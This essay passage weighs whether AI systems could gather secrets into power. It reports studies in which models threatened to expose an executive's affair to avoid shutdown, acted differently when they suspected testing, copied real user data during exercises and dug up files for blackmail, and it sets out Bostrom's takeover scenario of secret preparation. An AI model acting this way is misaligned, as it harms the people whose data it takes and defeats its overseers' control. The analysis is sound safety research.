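The provider's logs are the closest thing to an existing pool, since they hold text from many customers. Until recently, nobody could have read that much. Anthropic (2026) described a search of roughly 481 million transcripts for signs that its models had reached the internet when they shouldn't have. Software picked out 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. At ten minutes per transcript, one person would need more than 750 working years to review them. The transcripts came from Anthropic's own testing and training, but the same method would presumably work on customers'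 chats.

A search of the logs can still miss some of what they contain. Anthropic's earlier, quicker search missed one of the incidents it was meant to find. The AI agents that helped investigate the OpenAI episode also sometimes overlooked evidence or were confidently wrong.

Contracts and routine deletion limit what AI providers can do with business customers' text, but a court can suspend the deletion, as one did for OpenAI in 2025. Anyone who searched the saved logs would gain from them, but the models would learn nothing from the logs unless someone gave them access too.

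### Those who already hold many parties' secrets

Auditors and law firms have long been in a similar position. Four accounting firms audit nearly all of the largest American companies, so each sees unpublished results from competing companies every quarter. Large law firms learn of mergers before the public does. None of these firms has used this information to dominate the economy, and the best-known abuses were thefts by individuals. Scott London, a partner at the accounting firm KPMG, tipped off a friend about clients' results and went to prison in 2014. The lawyer Matthew Kluger passed on news of planned mergers while working at several law firms over about 17 years, until his arrest in 2011.

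Companies that run platforms face a stronger temptation, because they may compete with their own customers. In 2020 the European Commission accused Amazon of using unpublished data about independent sellers on its marketplace to guide its own retail business. Amazon disagreed, but in 2022 it made a binding commitment not to use such data. Cloud providers, including Amazon, also store the files of companies they compete with. There is no well-known case of a large provider reading those files to compete with a customer, though a customer might have trouble detecting it.

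Intelligence agencies have gone furthest in collecting private information. From 1970 the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to governments around the world. They rigged the machines so they could read the messages, as The Washington Post reported in 2020. Every day, the operation brought new messages from dozens of governments to one place. It helped the United States follow Iran's position during the hostage crisis of 1979 to 1981 and helped Britain in the Falklands War. But the Soviet Union and China never bought the machines, and the United States didn't come to dominate either country.

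This record is only partly reassuring. Crypto AG's customers kept buying for decades, so there may be other abuses that nobody has found. Auditors are also limited in ways that AI systems might not be. An accounting firm's knowledge is scattered among thousands of employees who each know a few clients, and a partner would need many accomplices to combine it, any of whom could go to the police. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that an AI system made of loyal parts could pursue secret long-term plans more easily than a human organization, because it would have no unhappy employees for rivals to recruit as informants. The silence of OpenAI's 1,200 agents fits that argument. But AI agents leave more evidence than people, because software can record every file they open and every message they send. Outside investigators used such records to reconstruct a narrow slice of the OpenAI episode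 in six days.

### Staying current and acting in time

A pool of secrets loses value as the facts in it change. Suppose a plan depends on 20 secrets, each of which changes once a month on average, and fails if any has changed. The chance that all 20 are still true after t years is e^(−20 × 12 × t), or 52% after one day and 1% after a week.

RealPage's proposed settlement relies on the same effect. RealPage may not use competitors' unpublished data when it recommends a rent. It may still train its models on such data if the data are at least 12 months old and don't come from current leases. The Justice Department notes that 12 months is the most common lease length, so by then most of the prices no longer apply.

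Live access to a company's mail and databases avoids the problem, and some secrets, such as a chemical formula or an executive's hidden debt, last for years.

Owners can react even to the theft of long-lasting secrets, and using a secret tends to alert them. If each use has a 10% chance of warning the other owners, the chance that 20 uses all go unnoticed is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. Using all 20 secrets at once avoids the warnings, but then all 20 have to be correct on the same day.

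The 10% is only an illustration, and the risk of exposure from a small theft can be much lower. The newswire hackers' ring traded on more than 800 stolen releases. If each trade had carried even a 1% chance of exposure, the ring would have had about a 0.03% chance of getting that far. It lasted partly because each trade was small compared with the market. Someone trying to defeat every rival would have to do things that are much easier to notice.

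To protect their source during the Second World War, the British limited how they used decoded German messages. Before attacking a supply ship they had learned about from these messages, they might send a plane to fly over it, so that the Germans would think the plane had found it. Even so, in February 1942 the German navy added a rotor to the machines its submarines used in the Atlantic, and the British could not read those messages for about ten months. The Germans had not discovered the codebreaking and made the change out of ordinary caution.

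AI systems have an advantage in speed. The newswire traders took ten minutes to act on one release, and software could have done so within seconds. Speed matters most where the contest takes place entirely on computers, as in trading or hacking. Moving ships or building factories takes longer, which gives the owners of the information time to respond.

### What models did with a company's mail

In most of these cases the gain goes to a provider, a customer or a government. Anthropic's 2025 experiment *Agentic Misalignment* tested whether a model would use private information for its own ends. The researchers gave 16 models from several developers a harmless business goal and control of a fictional company's email account, including the ability to send emails without anyone's approval. From the emails, a model could learn that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model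 down at 5 p.m. that day and replace it.

Many of the models threatened to reveal the affair unless the executive canceled the shutdown. In 100 runs each, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did so 96% of the time, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 79%. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini did so in 9% and 1% of runs in a version adapted for them. Blackmail almost disappeared when the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict over goals. Telling the models not to use personal affairs as leverage reduced blackmail but didn't end it.

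The setting was artificial. Anthropic emphasized that it had deliberately limited the models' choices (Fortune, 2025), and a real mailbox contains thousands of dull messages, not one affair and one shutdown notice close together. The models may also have realized that they were being tested, but that probably made them blackmail less often. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real, it resorted to blackmail in 55% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real and in 7% of those where it concluded that it was a test.

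According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in the evaluation. In one attempt to fix the behavior, the developers trained a model on examples of it behaving well in similar scenarios, but the rate of bad behavior fell only from 22% to 15%. Training on answers rewritten to include the model's ethical reasoning reduced the rate to 3%.

The score of zero calls for some caution. According to Haiku 4.5's system card, the safety report Anthropic published with the model, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes, Anthropic left out the full results because the model often remarked that it was being tested and Anthropic did not trust its behavior to be representative.

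*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) looked for new failures in 14 newer models from six developers. In one simulation, Gemini 3.1 Pro dug up a confidential personnel file to help a user blackmail another board member. In another, it went through an ex-wife's files to help a user in a settlement. The user gained in both cases. GPT-5.5 sometimes did the opposite and used files on a founder's laptop to warn investors that he was misleading them. The researchers searched for scenarios that would produce bad behavior, so these examples show that it can happen but not how often.

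The blackmail result also weakens the claim that someone would have to pool the secrets. A copy of a model that blackmails an executive needs only that executive's mail. A thousand copies with the same weights might do the same thing in a thousand companies without communicating. Together they could have considerable power over those companies for a few hours. But the victims could talk to one another, and if even one went to the police, companies everywhere would begin switching off the model.

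### Access without permission

AI systems have also reached private information that nobody meant to give them. Anthropic reviewed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organizations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a setup error had left them connected. In one incident, the model recognized that its target was a real company, assumed the exercise covered it, and copied user data in bulk.

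Anthropic attributed the incidents to reckless pursuit of the task and a tendency to explain away evidence that the systems were real. It found no sign that any copy had coordinated with others or pursued goals beyond the exercise. The incidents therefore show that a model can take information without its owner's consent, but not that it would collect secrets for later use. They happened without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released models. In a simulation of the most serious incident, newer models took harmful actions less often but still took some.

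People have also used AI for deliberate spying. CircleID reports that in September 2025, hackers used Anthropic's coding assistant against about 30 organizations, with AI doing 80 to 90% of the work without direct human control. Only a handful of the break-ins succeeded. The hackers gained the information, and nothing the model read was added to its weights.

At a hearing on June 11, 2026, Senator Mark Warner, the vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said that Anthropic's Mythos model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. He attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who heads the NSA. The hearing was mainly about other matters. The Senate Banking Committee's *AI and the American Dream* (2026) lists four witnesses from policy and industry groups. Rudd was not one of them, so nobody there could question him about the remark.

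There are good reasons not to take Warner's remark literally. An unnamed official told the Associated Press that the model had found weaknesses within hours, which did not mean it could exploit them in that time (Associated Press' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026)). The NSA declined to comment. The remark described a test the government ran on its own networks, according to Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn't hacked by AI. Here's what actually happened*. Shashank Joshi, who had quoted Warner in The Economist, later wrote that the result surely depended on other tools and very particular conditions, and that he should have added caveats. An outsider would also have to reach a closed network and then get the files out.

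Even the weaker version is worrying, because a hostile government with such a model might find the same flaws. But more than 100 security experts and executives wrote to the government that Mythos was "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. If they are right, several countries and companies can probably do much the same, which makes the world less safe without giving any of them a decisive lead. System owners can also use these models to find the flaws first.

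### Skill, information and power

Bostrom's argument in *Superintelligence* doesn't depend on an AI system starting out with secrets. The abilities he thinks could lead to a takeover include strategic planning, persuasion, hacking and technological research, and a system with those abilities could obtain the information it lacked. He imagines the system preparing in secret before it acts openly, which would keep the owners of that information from reacting. In his account, the size of the lead depends largely on how fast the system improves compared with its rivals, so missing information would delay it but not stop it.

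Bostrom's scenario is a serious objection to treating missing information as a permanent limit. However, to obtain secrets, a system must contact people, enter networks or run experiments, all of which take time and can attract attention. The scenario works only if the system is far better at hiding its activity than others are at detecting it. That would be much harder if rivals had similar AI systems.

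The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disagree more fundamentally in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that capability is different from power, and that people can limit the power they give to AI. They expect organizations to hand over important decisions slowly, after a system has proved reliable on less important ones. They also doubt that AI will do much better than trained people with simple tools at forecasting events such as elections, because much of the remaining error comes from things nobody can predict.

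Their view of forecasting fits mysteries, such as the result of a future election. It is less relevant to secrets that a single file could reveal, such as a submarine's location or a bidder's limit. The Pentagon has also adopted AI faster than their account of caution would suggest. It started using Claude in 2024 and was reportedly using AI to analyze targets in Iran by early 2026.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend ordinary security practices, such as giving each AI system only the access it needs for its task. An assistant that can open only the invoices folder has few secrets to pool or use as leverage. But it also can't answer a question about the contract behind an invoice, so a company that limits its assistant this way gets less use out of it.
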